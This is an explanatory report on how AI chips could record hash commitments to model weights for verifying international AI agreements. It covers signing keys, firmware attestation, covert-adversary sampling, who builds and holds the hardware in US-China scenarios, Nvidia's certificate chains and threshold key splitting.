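# Who Controls the Keys, Firmware and Hardware Behind Treaty Commitments to AI Model Weights

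## How a chip commits to model weights, and what the verifier must take on trust

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips to adjust the weights a little at a time, over weeks or months, until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so companies guard them closely, and a government that regards a model as an economic or military asset will do the same. This secrecy makes any international agreement on AI harder to verify. Suppose two rival states agree to train no model above a certain size, or to deploy only models that have passed an agreed set of safety tests. Each will want to know which models the other is training and running, but neither will hand over its weights to prove it is complying.

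Researchers have proposed a way around this in which the chips, or devices attached to them, would record short fingerprints of the weights in use. Inspectors could later compare these with the real weights under controlled conditions. So far the method exists only as proposals and prototypes of some parts, and no treaty relies on it. In the literature, the prover is the party that runs the hardware and has to show that it is keeping the agreement, and the verifier is the party that checks. These can be a company and its national regulator, but the harder case is between states, where the prover is a government acting together with its companies, normally on its own territory, and the verifier is a rival government or an international inspectorate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask readers to imagine the United States and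 China checking each other, and they expect the cheating to come from well-resourced state actors.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

The fingerprint is a hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, say 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one number in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows how to recover the file from the string, or how to find a second file that gives the same string. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, like a sealed envelope. Suppose a prover records the hash of a model's weights in March and gives inspectors a file in September. If the inspectors hash the file and get the same string, they know it is the March file and that the prover has not substituted a less dangerous model. Until it receives the file, the verifier learns almost nothing about the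 weights from the hash, unless it already has a copy and can recognise the hash. A weight commitment is a hash that the prover's hardware records for this purpose.

The designs also use digital signatures to show a verifier where a hash came from. Each chip contains a secret number, its device key, and the verifier has a matching public key. The chip calculates a signature from the device key and a message such as "hash 7c1e…, 14 March, 02:17". Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the device key signed exactly that message. The check fails if the time in the message is changed to 02:18. Organisations have keys too. A chip maker, for example, may use an authority key to vouch for the device keys of its chips or to approve the code they run.

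Firmware is low-level code built into a device. In these designs it determines what the chip hashes and when, so the verifier will want to know which firmware is running. A chip can provide an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the code it has loaded. In practice, this is something like a serial number and a hash of the firmware, and the verifier compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. Parts of this system are already on the market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, a procedure called secure boot checks at start-up that the firmware has a valid signature, and the chip issues attestation reports that a protected part of the accompanying processor can verify. Nvidia built these features to reassure cloud customers, who are much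 easier to reassure than a hostile government.

Every such chain starts from a root of trust, a component or key that every later check assumes is trustworthy but cannot prove to be so. On the H100, the root of trust rests on the fused keys. If someone copied them in the factory, the attestations would still verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar problem with firmware. In secure boot the firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might conceal that it is malicious.

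### Snapshots at random moments

The idea of having chips log their weights for treaty purposes dates from March 2023, when Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out a complete but high-level design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla was a 2022 large language model). He wanted a verifier to be able to detect a large training run that broke agreed rules, without seeing the prover's model, data or settings.

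The design relies on how developers train large models. The weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards, each a vector of millions or billions of values, and place one shard on each chip. The chips update their shards after every training step, so each chip's memory always contains an up-to-date piece of whatever model the cluster is training.

In Shavit's design, the firmware interrupts this work at random, with a small probability of briefly freezing the chip at each tick of its clock. The timing has to be unpredictable because a prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each freeze and restore the real ones afterwards. While frozen, the chip sends a copy of its shard, ω, to its host computer, which saves it in long-term storage that the prover controls. The verifier does not see this copy. The firmware then computes h = H(ω),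 where H is a hash function that both sides have publicly agreed on. It can do this efficiently if it uses the AI chip's own processing power.

The firmware can then keep the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, until an inspector comes to read it. This suits a secure data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its device key and send it to a central server that the verifier trusts. The chip must then wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work.

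Months later the verifier can present h and demand the matching shard. Only the original ω will match, so the prover must have stored every snapshot faithfully. One shard tells the verifier little without the other shards or even their number. The prover therefore also keeps a transcript of each training run (settings, data in order, intermediate versions of the weights) and gives the verifier hashes of it. The two sides then rerun parts of the transcript on a small cluster of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection, and check whether they lead to the logged shard. The shard must match its hash exactly, but the retrained weights can only match it approximately, because hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge. Shavit left open how to make this approximate comparison hard to fool. The methods available to him were rules of thumb, and other researchers had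 already published attacks on them.

In his worked example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a run on 1,000 chips for 30 days would leave about 3,000 hashes. More snapshots would give better evidence, but each one freezes the chip, which may hold up all the others working in step with it. The same procedure would also cover inference, the use of a finished model, because the weights are in memory then too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* treats inference as the particularly straightforward case.

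Nobody has built the whole system. Ansari puts it in the category "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a related system that commits to the intermediate values passing between blocks of a model during fine-tuning, and later recomputes a sample of them in trusted hardware. Its training overhead was 11 to 36 per cent, and for a model of 14 billion weights it had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 samples. Shavit thought provers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more easily than 20 per cent. His own snapshots record far less data, so these figures cannot be used to estimate his scheme's overhead, but they do suggest that detailed logging requires a lot of extra computation and storage.

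Later proposals often move the logging off the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor beside the chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory (later sections call this a guarantee processor). Other proposals would hash the traffic on a data centre's network links. Most of what follows applies to these devices too.

### Following one hash

Suppose the verifier's server receives a message from chip 4817 at 02:17, containing a hash and a valid signature. The verifier then knows only that someone or something with chip 4817's device key signed the hash. It wants to conclude that the prover was training a particular model, but that conclusion can fail in at least five places.

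The firmware may have read the wrong memory, because training programs differ in where they put the weights. A prover could leave an approved model in the region that the firmware hashes and run a different model stored elsewhere. The hash would be correct and would match a real file, which the prover could produce on demand. Shavit suggests logging the regions that supposedly contain the weights along with a copy of the program, so that inspectors can later use the program's code to work out where the weights really were. A more intrusive variant would let the chip run only code checked and signed by a server that the verifier trusts. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might encode the weights in innocent-looking data, and they list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

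The verifier must also trust the chip to compute the hash from the weights in its memory. Backdoored firmware could instead hash a file that the prover has prepared, and so could a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the chip's circuits. If the circuit produces a garbage hash, the prover will be unable to find weights that match, and even an honest prover will look guilty. To cheat with a false hash, the prover needs to know which file it belongs to. The serious worry is therefore collusion. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* raises the possibility that the prover and the chip maker, which writes the firmware, jointly build in a way to disable the logging. The design requires chip makers to sign only firmware that logs, but this doesn't help if the chip maker is colluding with the prover.

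The message may also not have come from chip 4817 at all. Anyone who extracts the chip's device key can sign messages on an ordinary computer, and the verifier's server cannot tell the difference. Scher and Thiergart identify the same weakness in schemes where chips report their location, since a stolen key would let the owner fake that location. Baker and colleagues require a key that the prover cannot read or overwrite without leaving traces. The qualification about traces matters because the prover has the chip in its own building for years. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and its enforcement of signed firmware.

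A record can also go missing. The prover may pass on a genuine message from 02:17 but suppress the one from 09:40, and the random timing makes gaps hard to interpret. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has about a 37 per cent chance of taking none in a given ten-day period. The compulsory acknowledgement is meant to prevent this suppression, because a chip stays frozen if its message never reaches the server. For records that remain on site, Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a count of the records it has made, in storage that the prover cannot alter. The chip would sign this count together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the prover cannot replay an old answer. Baker and colleagues also propose attaching to each record the computing time it accounts for. If the prover's chips ran for a million hours and its records account for only 800,000,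 the prover would have to explain the other 200,000.

Finally, the violation may be happening on a chip the verifier doesn't know exists. Such a chip sends no records, and even perfect records from declared chips can't reveal it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised data centres as a violation separate from unauthorised training, and most of the methods it lists for finding them, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, don't involve cryptography. Shavit's guarantee covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor. He wants an international directory of chip owners that starts at the factories, but concedes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold before 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that some chips would need an exemption because they are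 used for climate modelling or small-scale research.

Hidden chips could also sit in a building the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which the prover mixes chips that log with chips that do not. The non-logging chips exchange data without recording it, or an ordinary processor feeds unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. One remedy is for each compliant chip to require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them. But a neighbour with a stolen key could also present a certificate, so this remedy depends on the keys staying secret.

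### What the prover fears

The prover also has reasons to distrust the equipment, and no state will install a design that ignores them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) sets requirements for its monitoring device that address both sides' distrust. The device must keep the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the traffic it monitors, and it must not let the verifier extract the prover's secrets. The prover must also be able to confirm that the device computes and transmits the hashes correctly.

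The fear of leaks arises because the device that hashes the weights has to read them and can also send messages to the verifier. Hashes and encrypted messages both look like random characters, so malicious firmware could send encrypted stolen data in place of a hash. At 256 bits per message, sending a whole model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take more than 60 billion messages, but a password or an encryption key fits into one. Shavit's design gives the prover some protection, because the prover has its own copy of each shard and can recompute the hash to check what the chip sent. This works only if the prover can read the outgoing message, and even then the exact time it was sent could carry information. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore also pass the hashes through a device that resets their timing.

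A prover may worry even more that the monitoring could shut its chips down. If a chip must wait for the server's acknowledgement before it resumes work, whoever runs the server can stop the chip by not replying. The requirement keeps the prover from dropping records, but it also lets the verifier shut down the prover's chips, even if nobody intended that. Other proposals include this power on purpose, through licences that chips must renew to keep working. Ansari expects many states to find such concentrated power over their hardware unacceptable, and considers the objection more political than technical. Baker and colleagues sketch a softer version in which a known group of the prover's own chips grants the licences and the verifier can only watch. Keeping the hashes on the chip avoids the problem, but then the verifier must send inspectors to read them, and the prover must let them in.

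### The covert adversary

Despite its many openings for cheating, the approach may still work against a determined state, depending on what that state is determined to do. Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, meaning that it may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can keep looking compliant.

The term "covert adversary" comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell observed that cryptographers mostly designed protocols for two kinds of adversary. Semi-honest adversaries follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, while malicious ones may do anything. Protocols designed for semi-honest adversaries offer weak protection, and those that protect against malicious ones were too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate model for people and institutions willing to cheat only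 if they can avoid the embarrassment of being caught, and they named political and diplomatic settings among its applications.

Aumann and Lindell's definition requires that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a deterrence factor between 0 and 1. It does not guarantee that the cheating fails. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. Tampering with a single copy is therefore detected half the time, so ε = 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10 for a moderate amount of extra work. Aumann and Lindell leave ε adjustable because how high it needs to be depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose.

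A treaty verifier facing a covert adversary, which cares about being exposed, only has to make exposure likely. If the adversary did not care, the verifier would have to make violations impossible on every chip at all times. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a fraction p of records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random against the underlying data, it catches at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1 per cent, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of detection, whether the data centre produces a million records or a billion. Shavit would treat a prover's refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do.

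The checks are less likely to catch a prover who needs only a few false records. If ten in a million are enough, the same 3,200 checks find one about 3 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to target large training runs, which leave thousands of hashes on many chips, because the prover would have to falsify many of those hashes. The assumption about motives can also fail, since a government that expects a decisive advantage from one secret training run may accept a high risk of exposure, or stop caring about exposure once the run is finished.

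Sampling also works only if the check can detect a false record. If the prover uses a stolen device key to sign hashes of an innocuous model, and keeps that model's weights and training transcript on file, every record the verifier draws will match its data. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections of randomly chosen chips, with a formula for how many, on the grounds that most hardware attacks visibly damage the chip. Neither the inspections nor the 3,200 checks would detect a key theft that left no visible mark.

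## Who built the chip and who holds it

The factory that puts a device key into a chip is the easiest place to copy that key without leaving evidence. The manufacturer handles the chip's secrets before anyone else does, and the owner can then do almost anything to the chip for years. Making a chip and holding it allow different kinds of cheating, so the value of a weight commitment depends largely on which side made the chip and which side holds it.

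Making a chip takes several steps, usually at different companies. A design firm designs the circuits and writes the firmware. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then produces the chips. Another plant tests them and packages them with memory, and at some point a machine writes the first keys into each one. A party that controls these steps can keep copies of the keys, hide a Trojan in the circuits, or sign firmware that hashes the wrong file. It makes the change once, and the production line repeats it on every chip. But it has to act before delivery. Afterwards it can reach the chip only through connections the owner allows, so a backdoor that waits for a command over the internet is useless in a data centre with no outside connection.

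Once the chip is delivered, its owner chooses the programs it runs, supplies its electricity, decides which messages leave the building, and can open the chip and probe it. Physical attacks like these usually have to be repeated on each chip, and each one risks damage that an inspector could find. How much this limits an owner who wants to cheat depends on the kind of cheating. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips that are each paired with a guarantee processor. They estimate that evading rules on training would take a large number of compromised devices, whereas a few would be enough for some forbidden fine-tuning, and a single one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system.

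### American chips in Chinese data centres

When Chinese companies run Nvidia chips and the United States is the verifier, the verifier's side built the hardware and the prover holds it. The United States starts with a strong position in manufacturing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, such as Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication, mostly in countries allied with the United States. The verifier can get the true design and compare a suspect chip with it. The verifier also knows roughly how many chips the manufacturer sold.

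To forge commitments, the prover would have to extract device keys or get altered firmware past secure boot, which is difficult but perhaps not difficult enough. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial chip makers design their security for lower stakes than a treaty and test less thoroughly to release products sooner, and that buyers can't easily notice this.

The verifier's side could also forge commitments to frame the prover. If an American agency had copies of the device keys, it could sign the hash of a model that a Chinese company never ran, then demand the weights. The company would have nothing to hand over, so it would look the same as a company that had cheated. It could keep its own log of every message that left the building, but the agency could claim that the log was incomplete.

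China's more immediate fears are spying and shutdown, and American researchers have given it reasons to fear shutdown. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. They also suggest that reliable location reports could make it possible to deactivate chips found in export-controlled countries. China is the main target of US export controls.

The Chinese government made the accusation publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip, whose performance Nvidia had reduced to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that, according to American experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut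 them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that kill switches would mainly give hackers an opportunity. Nvidia could do little more than deny the accusation, because it is very hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function.

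The best-known tracking proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from the act becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's premises would also count, so the department could in principle comply without changing the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a smuggler who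 knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

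The industry's position on whether tracking is feasible has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the week of Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

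Neither the act nor this software concerns model weights, and an openly announced location report is not a backdoor. But Chinese officials can now see that the maker of their chips will add reporting functions under pressure from Washington, and they would probably be just as suspicious of a weight-hashing function from the same company.

Fewer of these chips are now arriving legally. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling licensed H200s. According to Eastland, it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure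 in the defence bill, would block sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle advanced AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. A verifier that relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss smuggled chips.

### Chips the prover made itself

China's alternative is to make its own chips, and Bessent attributed the scarcity of H200 orders to this. He also thought Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". A treaty verifier would need much firmer figures for their output than the public ones, which are scarce and often come from the US government. For example, in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year.

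China would face the same problem when verifying American chips in American data centres, because the prover would again be both the designer and the holder of the hardware. Under an agreement that bound both countries, each would be checking records from chips made by its rival.

This is the hardest case for the verifier because the prover doesn't have to break into anything. A ministry could keep a copy of every device key as the chips leave the factory, then sign hashes of a harmless model as if they came from thousands of chips while those chips train something else.

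Inspections and random checks would miss this, as they would any key theft that leaves no trace. Studying the chips more closely would not help much. Inspectors who suspect tampering with an American chip can compare it with the original design, but here the prover wrote the design, and any flaw in it would be in every chip they examined. They would have to understand the circuits well enough to find a hidden function, and even then they could not detect a copy of the keys in a ministry safe. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with its own factories could also secretly make chips that don't log at all.

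A covert adversary is therefore less deterred, because exposure would depend mostly on defectors, leaks and espionage. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons, but nobody can quantify the agencies' chances of success as they can for random checks.

The prover has little to fear from chips it built itself, because they contain no foreign backdoor and no foreign government can switch them off. A state would find this arrangement the easiest to accept, but the hashes those chips signed would prove almost nothing.

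The verifier's best option is to stop relying on the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential computations. Somebody has to build and hold that hardware too, but both sides have a better chance of checking a small, single-purpose device than a leading AI chip.

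### Parts from a third country

Few advanced AI chips come from a single country. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory packaged with them. A foundry receives the finished circuit layout and could alter it before production, for example by adding a Trojan that leaks the device key or freezes the chip on command. Once the chips have shipped, however, the foundry neither holds them nor receives their messages, so it would need a partner to use the Trojan. It could tell the prover how to extract the keys or the verifier how to reach the backdoor.

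A memory supplier has less power because it has no signing key. In principle, a rigged memory module could give the firmware one set of numbers to hash and the processor another set to compute with. But the module would have to detect which of the two was reading, and somebody would have to load it with a plausible false model, which would again require the prover's help.

A third country's involvement protects the two sides only if both consider it independent. China has little reason to see either Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, or South Korea, a US ally, as independent. To China, a chip designed in California and fabricated in Taiwan looks much like one made entirely by the verifier's side. If the prover sent its designs to a foundry friendly to the verifier, the foundry would also see the layout and could help the verifier.

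### Production under joint oversight

The two sides could instead supervise production together, which nobody has yet done for AI chips. Aarne and Petrie would begin with the design, because even a published one can contain a subtle weakness. They cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. They suggest that experts from the rival states develop the design together and justify each choice to one another, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out.

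The factory's machines would make only the agreed guarantee processor unless a representative of an international body authorised a change. Each bloc would have someone on site at all times. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, with chips assigned to testing sites at random. The finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and each customer would get a random assortment, so that a conspirator who produced a bad batch could not arrange to buy it.

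Inspectors would also take perhaps one finished device in a thousand and examine it much more closely, including detailed imaging of its circuits. If a cheat slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^n. Aarne and Petrie put this chance at 63 per cent for 1,000 devices. By the same formula, it is about 10 per cent for 100 devices and 0.1 per cent for one. Sampling at this rate could deter a state that needs thousands of compromised chips for a secret training run, but it does very little against one that needs a single compromised device to steal a model. The calculation also assumes that inspectors would recognise a compromised device when they examined it, and current detection methods can miss hardware Trojans.

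Joint oversight removes the maker's advantage, but the prover can still attack the chips in its own building after delivery. The chips therefore also need enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering.

For rivals who cannot work together this closely, Aarne and Petrie sketch a device that has two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then forge a record alone, but either could disable the device by making its own processor disagree, and the prover may not want its rival to have that power. They also consider letting each bloc build protective enclosures for the other's chips, but advise against letting each build the other's guarantee processors, since a deliberate flaw in the licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

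The table leaves out the holder's obvious ability to unplug a chip. Its last column is about disabling a chip against the holder's will.

| Who built the chip, and who holds it | Who could forge commitments | Who could spy through it | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's side built it, prover holds it (Nvidia chips in China) | The prover, by a physical attack or altered firmware; the verifier's side, with copied keys, to frame the prover | The verifier's side, if messages can leave the building | The verifier's side, through a licence or a hidden switch |
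| Prover built it and holds it (Chinese chips in China, American chips in the United States) | The prover, without touching the finished chip | Nobody on the verifier's side | Nobody |
| A third country fabricated it or supplied its memory | The same parties as without the third country, plus any side that the supplier secretly helps | The verifier's side, with the supplier's help | The foundry or its partner, through a Trojan |
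| Both sides oversaw production, prover holds it | The prover, by a physical attack; either side, if it got a flaw past the other's inspectors | The verifier's side, but only through such a flaw | Whoever controls a licence, if there is one; either bloc, if each supplies a processor |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI, though not yet anything this intrusive. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Specialists interviewed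 for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries might arrange to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is closer to what a verification agreement would cover, but sharing methods doesn't require either country to let the other check anything.

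Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when the two countries would negotiate them. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. No international agreement in force requires a state to record commitments to AI model weights.

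## Who holds the signing keys

A device key can show that a particular chip signed a hash. But a verifier receiving messages from 10,000 device keys also has to know that the keys belong to 10,000 real chips. The holder of an authority key vouches for each device key by signing a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who accepts the authority key then accepts the device key too.

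A thief who has chip 4817's device key can send false hashes for that chip only. A thief who has the authority key can generate thousands of new keys on a laptop, certify them all, and present the verifier with a data centre that doesn't exist, but can't sign for chip 4817. The holder of the authority key can also refuse to certify a real chip, or withdraw the certificate of one already in use.

### The life of a device key

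Factories often use key injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates the secret key and writes it in, for instance by burning tiny fuses. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, rules out injection because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. The chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise in its circuits and keep it in storage that only the noise generator can write to. The factory then reads out only the public key. A key can also come from physical irregularities in the chip or its enclosure. The essay considers a combination of noise and irregularities in the chip the most promising design.

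A key generated on the chip can still be compromised. As many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing, according to Flashbots, and one of them could extract the key while the chip is unprotected. The designer could also have rigged the noise generator. If it encrypted 1, 2, 3 and so on with the designer's own secret, its output would pass any statistical test inspectors ran, but the designer could recompute every key.

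Flashbots also suggests generating the key later, when an inspector verifies the chip or its operator receives it, so that fewer people have access to the chip while it holds a key. Under a treaty, though, the operator is the prover, and a prover left alone with a new chip could hand over a public key generated on a laptop and claim that it came from the chip. The verifier's people would therefore have to be present when the key is generated.

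Once certified, a device key may stay in use for years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG, in which a sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a guarantee processor and erases the key if it detects tampering. The authority can also revoke a key's certificate by announcing that it no longer vouches for the key. Signatures made with the revoked key remain mathematically correct, so a verifier that doesn't check for revocations will still accept them. A broken chip may still contain a working key, which is a good argument for Aarne and Petrie's proposal that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

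### Nvidia's chain of certificates

Nvidia already runs a system like this for its commercial customers. In its device attestation manual, updated in March 2026, Nvidia describes four levels of keys for the switch trays that connect the AI chips in its large racks. The root key certifies itself and an intermediate key that Nvidia keeps at its headquarters. The headquarters key certifies intermediate keys for each manufacturing facility, and those certify the device key in each tray. The device key sits in a small security chip, and the chip's manufacturer certifies another key inside it.

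A verifier checks a tray's attestation by following the certificates from the tray's device key up to Nvidia's root. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the fingerprints of a root and its intermediates, so that outsiders would notice if the company substituted another certificate.

The ConnectX-9, an Nvidia network card, generates two further certificates every time it starts. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the running firmware. Network cards could matter for a treaty. In *Part II* of the flexHEG study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider them the most promising component for outside developers to turn into a guarantee processor. Nvidia is less forthcoming about the AI chips themselves. *NVIDIA GPU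 Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the attestation process for the H100 generation from scattered sources because public specifications are lacking.

Nvidia tells customers that attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The root certificate can't establish anything more, such as which model the chip ran. "Genuine" means only that Nvidia has certified the chip's key, so a laptop would pass the same check if Nvidia had certified a key on it. Nvidia also states that only the attesting component holds its private key. If this is true, Nvidia can't produce signatures for a tray it has already sold, but a foreign verifier has to take Nvidia's word for it.

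Nvidia keeps considerable power over its chips after selling them. Nvidia explains that a separate root signs the lists of approved firmware hashes. An online service, described in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid. Each request identifies the certificate, so Nvidia can tell which device someone is checking and when. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver or start-up firmware is "no longer usable" and that users must switch to another version. Running the checking software locally only partly removes this dependence on Nvidia. Intel offers a local verifier for Nvidia chips but notes that the verifier still relies on Nvidia's service for approved hashes and revocation status.

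The approved values can also be wrong without anyone cheating. Nvidia has warned that repairing a chip by permanently deactivating a faulty memory channel changes its measurements, so older drivers fail to recognise it as genuine. A cloud customer can fix this by updating the driver. Between rivals, the same failure would look like tampering, and they would have to rely on Nvidia to say that it wasn't.

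### A single custodian

The cheapest arrangement would leave the authority key with the manufacturer. Nvidia could then certify fake chips or block genuine ones, perhaps under a secret order from the US government. This would give the American side another way to frame a Chinese prover or cut off its chips. If the prover is an American company, China, as the verifier, would instead worry that Nvidia will certify a fictitious cluster to account for computing time spent on a forbidden training run.

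A host state with its own authority key could certify any fake, and nobody abroad could block its chips. Governments run such systems for themselves. According to the Committee on National Security Systems' *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy*, the US National Security Agency operates the root authority for American national security systems, and member agencies may run their own authorities beneath it. This works because all the agencies answer to the same government, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept the NSA's certificates as evidence of what American chips were doing.

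An international inspectorate could also certify fakes and block genuine chips, but neither state could do so alone unless it infiltrated, bribed or hacked the inspectorate. Hacking is a realistic threat. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and issued a false certificate for Google, which somebody then used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. An intelligence service would value an inspectorate's key more than DigiNotar's.

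The harm from blocking depends on the rest of the design. If the chips only report, a chip without a certificate keeps running, but its records don't count and the prover looks evasive. If chips refuse to work with uncertified neighbours, withdrawing a chip's certificate disables it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through verification equipment.

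### Splitting the authority key

Cryptographers can split a signing key among n holders so that any t of them can sign together, but fewer cannot. If the secret is 5, for example, they can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and give three holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and read off the secret. A single holder learns nothing, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and they replace the line with a curve when t is greater than 2.

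In threshold signing, each holder computes part of a signature from its own share of the key, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. The holders never combine the shares themselves, because the complete key would then exist in one place and someone could copy it. They can also generate the shares jointly, so that nobody has the whole key even at the start.

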